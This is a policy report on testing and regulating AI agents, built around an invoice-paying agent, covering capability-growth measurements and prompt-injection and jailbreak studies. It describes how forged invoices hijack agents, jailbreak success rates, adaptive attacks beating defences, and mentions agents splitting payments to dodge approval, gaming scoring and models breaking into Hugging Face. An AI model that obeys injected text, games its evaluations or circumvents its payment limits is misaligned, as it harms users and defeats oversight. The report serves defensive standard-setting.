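| Event that triggers a test | A new or heavily modified model, or a step in its training | A launch, a change to the agent, or a date in the calendar |
| Evidence accepted | Mostly the provider's own evaluations, with some outside review | Attempts at forbidden actions, inspection of settings, logs |

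For capability jumps, the most important difference is what triggers a test. An agent can gain a payment tool without any change to its model, and a provider can release a new model between an agent's scheduled tests.

Agent standards and model-testing rules are most alike in the evidence they use, since both rely heavily on companies testing themselves. The Illinois audits are one exception. A federal draft called GAAIA would be another, as it requires assessment by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Models are harder to audit than agents, though. An auditor can easily check an agent's payment limit, but finding out whether a model could help a novice make a weapon takes specialists and, ideally, access to a version without its safeguards.

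### The invoice agent under both

The accounting software firm built the invoice agent by writing instructions and connecting tools, without training a model. Duties that start at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations therefore don't apply to it. Training the model further on old invoices would probably not change this in California, because the law there defines a frontier developer as someone who used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

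Yet this firm sets the agent's payment limit. It could raise the limit from 5,000 euros to 500,000 tomorrow, and none of the model-level rules would require a test. The EU's rules on high-risk systems probably wouldn't cover the agent once they take effect, because paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use. If the agent chatted with suppliers, EU transparency rules would require it to tell them they were dealing with an AI, but would not limit how much money it sent.

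The harm thresholds leave a similar gap. At 100,000 euros a day, the agent would have to pay fraudsters for more than 20 years to lose a billion dollars, and California counts only losses from a single incident. If the agent split an invoice to avoid asking for approval, the wholesaler would consider it a serious failure, but it would not be a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception counts only if the model deceives its frontier developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

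Small losses can add up if many agents share a weakness. If 10,000 companies ran invoice agents with these limits on the same model, an attack that worked on all of them could cost a billion euros in a day. SB 53 does not specify whether that would be one incident or 10,000. A sensible regulator would want to treat it as one, because the flaw would be in the shared model and only the provider could see the pattern.

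Agent standards and rules on testing models each miss most of the problems the other is meant to catch. An agent standard would catch the higher payment limit, the split invoice and the forged invoices, but sending the agent 200 forged invoices doesn't show whether its model can help design a pathogen.

### Whether a model's refusals carry over to agents

Two experiments from 2024 showed that models of that time could behave safely in tests but unsafely inside some agents. A law on models therefore could not be relied on to protect users of agents indirectly.

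*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime, which the researchers varied to make 440. One task was to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and contact them. The agents had simulated tools, so their actions had no real effects, and the researchers scored how much of each task an agent completed.

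Given the harmful requests alone, Mistral Large 2 refused only about 1%, GPT-4o refused 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%. The researchers adapted a chatbot jailbreak, a fixed piece of text meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding it to the requests cut refusals to 14% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents also remained competent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score for completing the harmful tasks rose from about 14% to 69%.

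*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested the same models as chatbots and as agents that use a web browser, giving them requests for 100 harmful behaviours. Models that refused as chatbots often went ahead as agents. When people reworded the requests, the agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 behaviours, and the one based on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

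Web agents seem to be easier to misuse than standalone models partly because of their design. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (Chiang et al., 2025) identified three features that made misuse easier: putting the user's goal into the system instructions, generating actions over several steps, and feeding the model observations of web pages. The agent developer makes all three choices, often after the model's provider has finished testing.

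These rates are too old to estimate how often a 2026 model would comply, because providers have since had two years to train their models on agent tasks. But safeguards are still far from reliable. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) reported that developers were releasing models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people could consistently circumvent.

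The experiments also tested how models respond to users with bad intentions. The invoice agent's bookkeeper is honest, so the main worry is a stranger who sends a forged invoice. A model that refuses every request for a fake passport could still follow instructions hidden in that invoice as white text on a white background.

For a standard, the method is more useful than the rates. A developer can give the same forbidden requests to the bare model and the finished agent. If the agent complies more often, the provider's results do not apply to the agent. The comparison takes few resources, and the developer can repeat it with each new model.

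### Whether safety belongs to the model

In the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that whether an output is harmful depends mostly on its context, which the model often lacks. Their main example is a phishing email. A model asked to write a persuasive message to a company's staff cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, and the text may be identical in both cases. The harmful part is often a link or attachment added later. They concluded that most defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters.

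The argument fits the invoice agent well. A payment of 4,000 euros to a new supplier could be fraudulent or routine, and software can tell which by checking it against the company's order records. A model trained to treat new suppliers as suspicious would block some honest payments and still miss a good forgery.

Agent standards do not suit some dangers, as the laws and company frameworks assume. If a user gets instructions for making a pathogen, the harm happens in a laboratory that no software developer controls. The user needs no tools or permissions, so an execution control has no action to block. The model's provider can have experts test for this knowledge, filter it out of the training data, or refuse to release the model. It makes little sense to ask thousands of agent developers to repeat such tests. Most would lack the expertise, and some would be handling dangerous information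 for the first time.

Hacking is somewhere in between. A model that finds security flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so context matters a great deal. Providers can ask for some of that context. METR's example framework would make users prove their identity before using advanced hacking abilities. An agent developer can also limit what the agent connects to, which prevents some attacks but does not stop a user from copying the agent's code and running it elsewhere.

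Model-level limits fail in a different way when a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can then retrain the model to remove its refusals. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They consider careful filtering of training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Testing these models before publication matters more than testing them afterwards, because the provider cannot recall the copies.

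Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most of what an office agent does, though their critics are right about a few very severe dangers. Duties should fall on whoever has the information and the means to prevent a particular harm. The model provider is best placed to prevent harms involving pathogens, and the agent developer those involving payments. Neither is well placed to prevent prompt injection, which exploits a weakness in the model to misuse a tool the developer added, so both need duties to deal with it.

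### What each party has to tell the other

According to Bengio and colleagues, no single actor can ensure that agents are safe. Shared responsibility only works if information moves between the parties, and the present rules require little of that. To test the invoice agent properly, the accounting software firm needs to know from the provider:

- the exact version of the model, with notice before it changes
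- how often prompt injection succeeded in the provider's tests, with which tools and how many attempts
- which safeguards are part of the model, and which run separately on the provider's servers and might not cover every customer
- which uses the provider forbids or has not tested

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring this. Signatories must give companies that build on their models the necessary documentation within 14 days of a request, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay. The standard form covers the model's version, approved uses, technical requirements and training data, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It does not list attack success rates, which would belong in the safety report that the provider sends to the AI Office. An agent developer could therefore receive complete documentation and still not know how easily a forged invoice might hijack the model.

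Fourteen days is also too long if the developer has already switched models. An agent standard could solve this by requiring the developer to have the documents before it starts using the new model. Providers that wanted the business would then have a reason to prepare them in advance. Developers in the EU can also complain to the Commission, which now has a channel for companies that believe a provider's documentation falls short, as 高 reported.

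Providers have a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full account of which attacks work would help attackers. SB 53 allows companies to redact published documents to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. A success rate with a short description of the test reveals much less than the attacks themselves, and providers could share the rest with customers in confidence.

The provider also needs information from those using its model. It needs to know roughly what kinds of tools the model is controlling, since a test without a payment tool may miss the failures that matter. It also needs reports of successful attacks and of attempts by the agent to get around its limits. If three wholesalers see the same strange payment, each may treat it as a bug, while the provider could recognise an attack on its model. To start with, it would usually be enough to report the model version, the tools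 involved, the forbidden action and the number of attempts. Reports do not have to include customers' invoices.

None of the model-level rules described here requires an agent developer to send such a report. California allows any member of the public to report a critical safety incident to the state, but its definition of such an incident excludes nearly everything that could go wrong with an invoice. Even regulators can learn of an incident only after it becomes public. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, a leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高.

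Both sides also need a plan in case the model is suddenly withdrawn. The Commission can already restrict a model in the EU, and a kill switch law could stop one in the United States. The invoice agent might then lose its model halfway through a batch of payments. The provider should warn its customers if it can, and the developer should hold unfinished payments for a person to handle. Switching automatically to another company's model would keep payments going, but the developer would know whether this was safe only if it had already tested the agent with that model.

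## Measurements of how fast agent capabilities change

Since late 2024, the length of the software and hacking tasks that the best models can complete has doubled roughly every four to five months. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A developer who runs safety tests once a year could be running a much more capable agent than the one that passed.

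### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of agent capability is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds some details:

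1. METR collects tasks that software can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The current suite has 228.
2. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings and uses an expert's figure.
3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

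The curve is log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Horizons at 80% reliability are about one-fifth as long as those at 50%. If β has the value this ratio implies, an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of 2 hours at 80% and about 3 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is the one that matters to a company whose agent pays bills, but it is a rough extrapolation because METR does not have enough short tasks to measure 99% reliability.

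GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That estimate is very uncertain. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's original interval was 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

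METR has since had to rely on other evidence. In September 2026 it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of one AI-training task and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

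The doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196.5 days for the period since 2019, according to METR's January 2026 release of the current suite. Metavert gives about 129 days for models since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March 2026, METR reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A standard can therefore use the growth rate to schedule tests, but whether an agent passes should not depend on whether its horizon is seven hours or nine.

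The same proportional increase in task length can also represent different gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures time horizons for hacking. In each task, an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

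In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The suite also had only six tasks that took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Because models can already solve its longest tasks, the suite can establish that a model is very capable but can't measure how much more capable the next one is.

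A standard written in November 2025 and based on an 8-month doubling time would have been out of date within three months. Standards should leave this number to a body that can revise it quickly.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some critics thought the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, separately considering two skills an attacker needs: exploiting known flaws and discovering new ones.

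Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured exploitation capabilities by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was easy to miss at first. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the selected organisations received a much stronger one. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, so the difference became clear only when researchers released harder tests.

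The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, which is heavily audited software. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

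A model can jump in one ability and improve much less in a closely related one. A single overall score could miss this, which is a reason to test separately the abilities that would let a particular agent get around its limits.

People still disagree about whether to call Mythos a break in the trend. *Claude Mythos #3*, a blog post, argues that the model is roughly where one would expect given its size and date, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is itself a break. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, identifies an earlier notable jump with Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos. The distinction matters for forecasting, but much less to a developer whose agent gains the ability either way.

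A period without large jumps is poor evidence that no jump is coming. In August 2025, less than eight months before Mythos Preview, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been faster than usual but without any very large jumps.

### More capability from the same model

An agent can also improve while its model stays the same, and laws based on counts of training operations do not cover such gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques such as giving a model tools, building scaffolds, improving prompts and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. The estimate was more than a fivefold increase for most techniques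 and more than a twentyfold increase for some.

Those estimates come from much weaker models, and newer evidence on scaffolds is mixed. METR tested its tasks with Claude Code and Codex, two companies' own scaffolds for coding agents, and found no difference, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. But AISI says its simple scaffold understates what models can do with a stronger one. A developer therefore has to measure how a new scaffold affects its own agent.

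Agents perform better with more computing at run time. AISI also tests agents on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that an agent has to take over step by step. It allows up to 100 million tokens on these ranges, 40 times its usual cap, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens. On the shorter hacking tasks, removing the cap raises success rates so much that AISI can no longer calculate a horizon.

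Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that differences in how well models use extra output might explain why only some measures show a sudden acceleration. If the hypothesis is right, a spending limit that was safe with last year's model may let this year's model do much more.

A model can change while keeping the same name. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed one of two cyber ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A developer that records only the name "Mythos Preview" would not know which checkpoint its agent used.

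A test with a weak scaffold or too few tokens can hide a jump in capability. To avoid this, METR first tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also checks whether the agent gamed the scoring, which would make it look more capable than it is. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate, according to Metavert.

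### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. For example, small models got almost no three-digit sums right, but accuracy rose sharply beyond a certain model size.

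*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many apparent jumps in language models' abilities to the choice of metric. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets most digits right still scores close to zero. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models just by choosing a harsh enough metric.

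One of AISI's cyber ranges has 32 steps, which makes the point easy to work through. Suppose an agent has to complete every step and succeeds at each one independently with probability p. Its chance of finishing is p³²:

- at p = 90%, about 3%
- at p = 95%, about 19%
- at p = 98%, about 52%

Raising the agent's success rate on each step by eight percentage points takes it from almost never finishing the task to finishing half the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so their numbers will differ, but success on long tasks does tend to rise sharply as each step becomes more reliable.

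Schaeffer and colleagues attribute jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which is the better explanation in many cases. This helps forecasters, because testers who record how many steps an agent completes, as AISI does, can see it getting close to the end of an attack before it gets there. But someone running the network may still see harm arrive suddenly, because harm often occurs only when the agent finishes. An agent that gets through 31 steps has not taken over the network, and an invoice agent that plans a split payment but doesn't send it has not lost any money.

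Fixed defences can also make changes abrupt. A sandbox contains an agent only until the agent can find and exploit a flaw in it, so the sandbox can fail suddenly even if the agent's capability rises by the same small amount every week. *5 Takes on Mythos* describes Mythos as showing a "dangerous threshold effect" of this sort.

### How much can change between reviews

If capability doubles every d months and a developer reviews its agent every T months, capability can grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) between reviews. The table gives this factor for four doubling times.

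| Doubling time | Yearly review | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 months | 64 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

At the recent doubling time of about 4 months, measured capabilities rise eightfold between yearly reviews and about 1.7-fold between the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires. When AISI revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, the estimated rise between yearly reviews roughly doubled, although no developer had changed its schedule.

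The last row may become relevant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a 4-month doubling time would become 2 months, and time horizons would grow as much between quarterly reviews as they now do between half-yearly ones.

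The formula assumes smooth growth, but a lead of 7 months, like that of Mythos Preview, multiplies capability by a further 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, all at once. An agent that switched to such a model the day after a quarterly test could therefore be almost six times as capable by the next test (3.4 × 1.7).

### What a longer horizon means for harm

A 10-hour time horizon refers to the amount of human labour an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone, as METR explained in January 2026. Agents usually finish such work much faster than people do.

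It also doesn't mean that the agent can do any job that takes a person 10 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, and real work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research tasks, which works out at about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but other studies also find a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, 44% of the tasks that people found easy were hard for agents.

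These results are only partly reassuring for safety, because success at getting around a limit is often easy to check. A program can immediately confirm that an agent has escaped from a sandbox or sent a payment, whereas judging a research plan may take months. Models have improved fastest at tasks with checkable results, so the benchmarks may measure an agent's ability to break its limits better than its ability to do its job.

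The damage also depends on what the agent can access. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. When an agent's horizon rises, its existing limits need review, but the size of the possible loss still depends on its permissions.

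### Expiry dates, margins and triggers

These measurements support a rule that every model-dependent test result should have an expiry date. To set one, a developer needs the agent's measured capability h, the level L at which current safeguards would become inadequate, and the doubling time d in months. If the trend continues, the agent will reach L after d × log₂(L/h) months.

Suppose L is the eight-hour hacking threshold in METR's example framework. If an agent's horizon on hacking challenges is one hour and the doubling time is 4 months, the agent is three doublings, or 12 months, from L. The developer then subtracts a safety margin for jumps. Subtracting the 7-month lead of Mythos Preview leaves 5 months. Subtracting 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, gives a negative number, so the developer would need stronger safeguards today. Which margin to use depends on how bad a failure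 would be. Seven months seems enough for the invoice agent with its daily cap, but a power company should probably use 13.

Small developers cannot run METR's tests, and they rarely know L. A standard could set a default expiry of three months for them and shorten it if the doubling time falls. The test should give the agent at least the tools and computing budget it will have when deployed, and the report should state both.

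A standard also needs triggers for retesting based on measured capability, because a fixed schedule can miss a jump. One trigger could be a published horizon or index showing that the agent's model is more than about 1.7 times as capable as the one tested, which is the rise a quarterly schedule already allows. Another could come from the developer's own tests. The accounting software firm could keep ten tasks that its agent should not be able to complete, such as getting a 12,000-euro invoice paid without approval in a simulated bank, and record each month how many steps the agent completes. If the agent gets noticeably further than before, the firm repeats the full safety test. If it completes most of the tasks, the firm also needs harder ones.

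The case for expiry dates is strong because AISI and METR find similar growth with different tasks. The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker because both series cover software and hacking rather than office work, and the margin depends largely on one model.

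## Experiments on adversarial testing

Adversarial test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In one US government experiment, known attacks on an agent succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks written by the testers succeeded 81% of the time. Either result would satisfy a standard that requires only "adversarial testing", so the standard has to describe the attacker as carefully as the agent.

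### How AgentDojo tests an agent

A test of this kind combines an ordinary task, a set of tools, an action the agent must not take, an attacker with stated powers, and a check of what the agent did. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a set of such tests that other researchers still use. One case is close to the invoice agent's job:

1. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file.
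2. The agent has 11 banking tools, which act on a simulated bank.
3. The attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
4. The attacker can plant text in material the agent reads, in a place an outsider could realistically reach, but cannot change the user's request.
5. When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the simulated bank's records to see whether the money moved.

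Some other tests use a second language model as the judge in step 5. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

AgentDojo simulates office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. It pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting, so the 16 tasks and 9 goals in banking make 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases. By June 2026 there were more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

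Besides the attack success rate, AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes without an attack and how many it completes correctly during one. A standard needs these figures too, because an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

In 2024 tests, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, but success rates varied widely. With GPT-4o, 92% of attacks in the Slack setting succeeded, while attacks pursuing one goal in the travel setting never did. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. Upgrading a model could therefore allow an agent to complete a malicious payment that it would previously have failed to make.

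A small developer can run AgentDojo with a few commands, using the free package described in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*. The accounting software firm would learn something about its model this way, but nothing about its ledger, inbox and payment code. It would have to write test cases for those itself.

### New attacks and repeated attempts

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Staff and colleagues from the UK's AISI then developed new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, and the best of these attacks succeeded on 81% of the remaining tasks.

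The testers had not practised on those tasks, so the attack must have exploited something more general than the wording of a few emails. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a fraudster might not need to know much about a particular company's agent to hijack it.

A second experiment measured the effect of repeating attacks. CAISI used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. With one attempt at each, the average success rate was 57%. When the testers repeated every attack 25 times, it rose to 80%.

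The rise is smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% success rate would almost never all fail. Some attacks evidently failed repeatedly, while others worked quickly. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately. This makes sense for the invoice agent as well, since an average would combine minor outcomes, such as replying politely to a stranger, with serious ones, such as paying a stranger 5,000 euros.

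### Competitions with prize money

Gray Swan, an American security startup, pays members of the public to attack agents. Contestants do not know which company's model they are attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large competition for agents, which covered 44 scenarios such as shopping and health care. A successor with 41 scenarios followed in late 2025. Figures for the newest competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

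| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Contestants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 | 5.7 million |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

The models, scenarios and rules changed, and the contestants had more practice, so security may have improved despite the similar rates in the last row. In the November 2026 competition, rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That competition included direct attempts to make models misbehave as well as prompt injection, so its figures are only a rough guide to the risk from a forged invoice.

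The success rate also depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per session. In spring 2025, Zou and colleagues counted per session and got an average of 12.7%, almost four times the rate in the table. By this count, attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time, and attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time. For forbidden actions, such as an illicit purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Agents that read email from strangers are exposed to the hidden attacks, which succeeded more often.

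*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes what an attacker could do in the second competition. Contestants controlled part of one email, file or web page. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take, but they got only one turn. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide the attack from the user. Software usually checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

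Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this length, because real attackers usually know less. That bound may not hold for a product on general sale, because a fraudster can subscribe to the accounting firm's software, set up an imaginary company and practise on its invoice agent for as long as the subscription lasts.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, but contestants still beat it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. Across all models, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also stresses that at least one attack worked against every model.

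Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had beaten the weaker models seldom worked on Opus 4.5. A shared, confidential collection of attacks that beat the most robust model would therefore give every small developer a demanding test at little cost.

Across all the models in the competition, capability had no statistically significant relationship with attack success. But on the same set of saved attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time. A developer can only find out whether another upgrade helps by repeating the tests.

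Gray Swan has since held the competition repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for a new version in October. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week contest in which participants attack agents in the form companies sell them. These agents are a more relevant target for a standard on agents because they include the developer's own scaffold.

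Model providers also publish figures. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). That means 2.87% of the indirect injections succeeded, close to the 3% in the forged-invoice example.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A developer might respond to these figures by adding a defence, such as a filter for hostile text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences of various kinds. Most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

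For each defence, the researchers chose an attack method likely to work against it, then used software to propose attacks, observe the results and improve the attacks over many rounds. They also held a contest with more than 500 people. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that rely on careful prompting, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The contestants found a successful attack for every scenario in their part of the study, including those where the fixed attacks had never worked.

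Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should have a large computing budget, because the tests are meant to show whether a defence works, not how long it delays an attacker. In their view, a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure.

A text that works on one customer's invoice agent will probably work on many others. An attacker who spends 10,000 euros on computing to steal 5,000 from one customer could therefore still profit by reusing the text, so the tester's budget should reflect the money at risk across all customers.

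Testers also need to state what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see inside the model, those who see its probability scores and those who see only its answers. An agent built on a closed model mostly has to withstand the last group. If the model's weights are public, a realistic test gives the attacker full access to them. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, classifies attackers by position: an outsider, someone who controls material the agent reads, a compromised supplier of components, an insider, and a compromised online service. The forged invoice comes from the second type. A test limited to that type would miss an attacker who had taken over the bank's connection to the agent.

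### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers send the invoice agent 300 forged invoices and it pays none. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p = 1%. A success rate above 1% would therefore have produced at least one payment more than 95% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n.

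A success rate of 1% is still high for an inbox that anyone can write to. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table repeats the calculation for tests of other sizes.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Chance that 100 forged invoices produce a payment, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
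| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

If some attempts succeed, the true success rate could be higher than the measured one. In the earlier example, the agent paid six of 200 forged invoices, a measured rate of 3%, but the true rate could be almost 6%. A standard should judge an agent by the upper figure, which would also give developers a reason to run larger tests.

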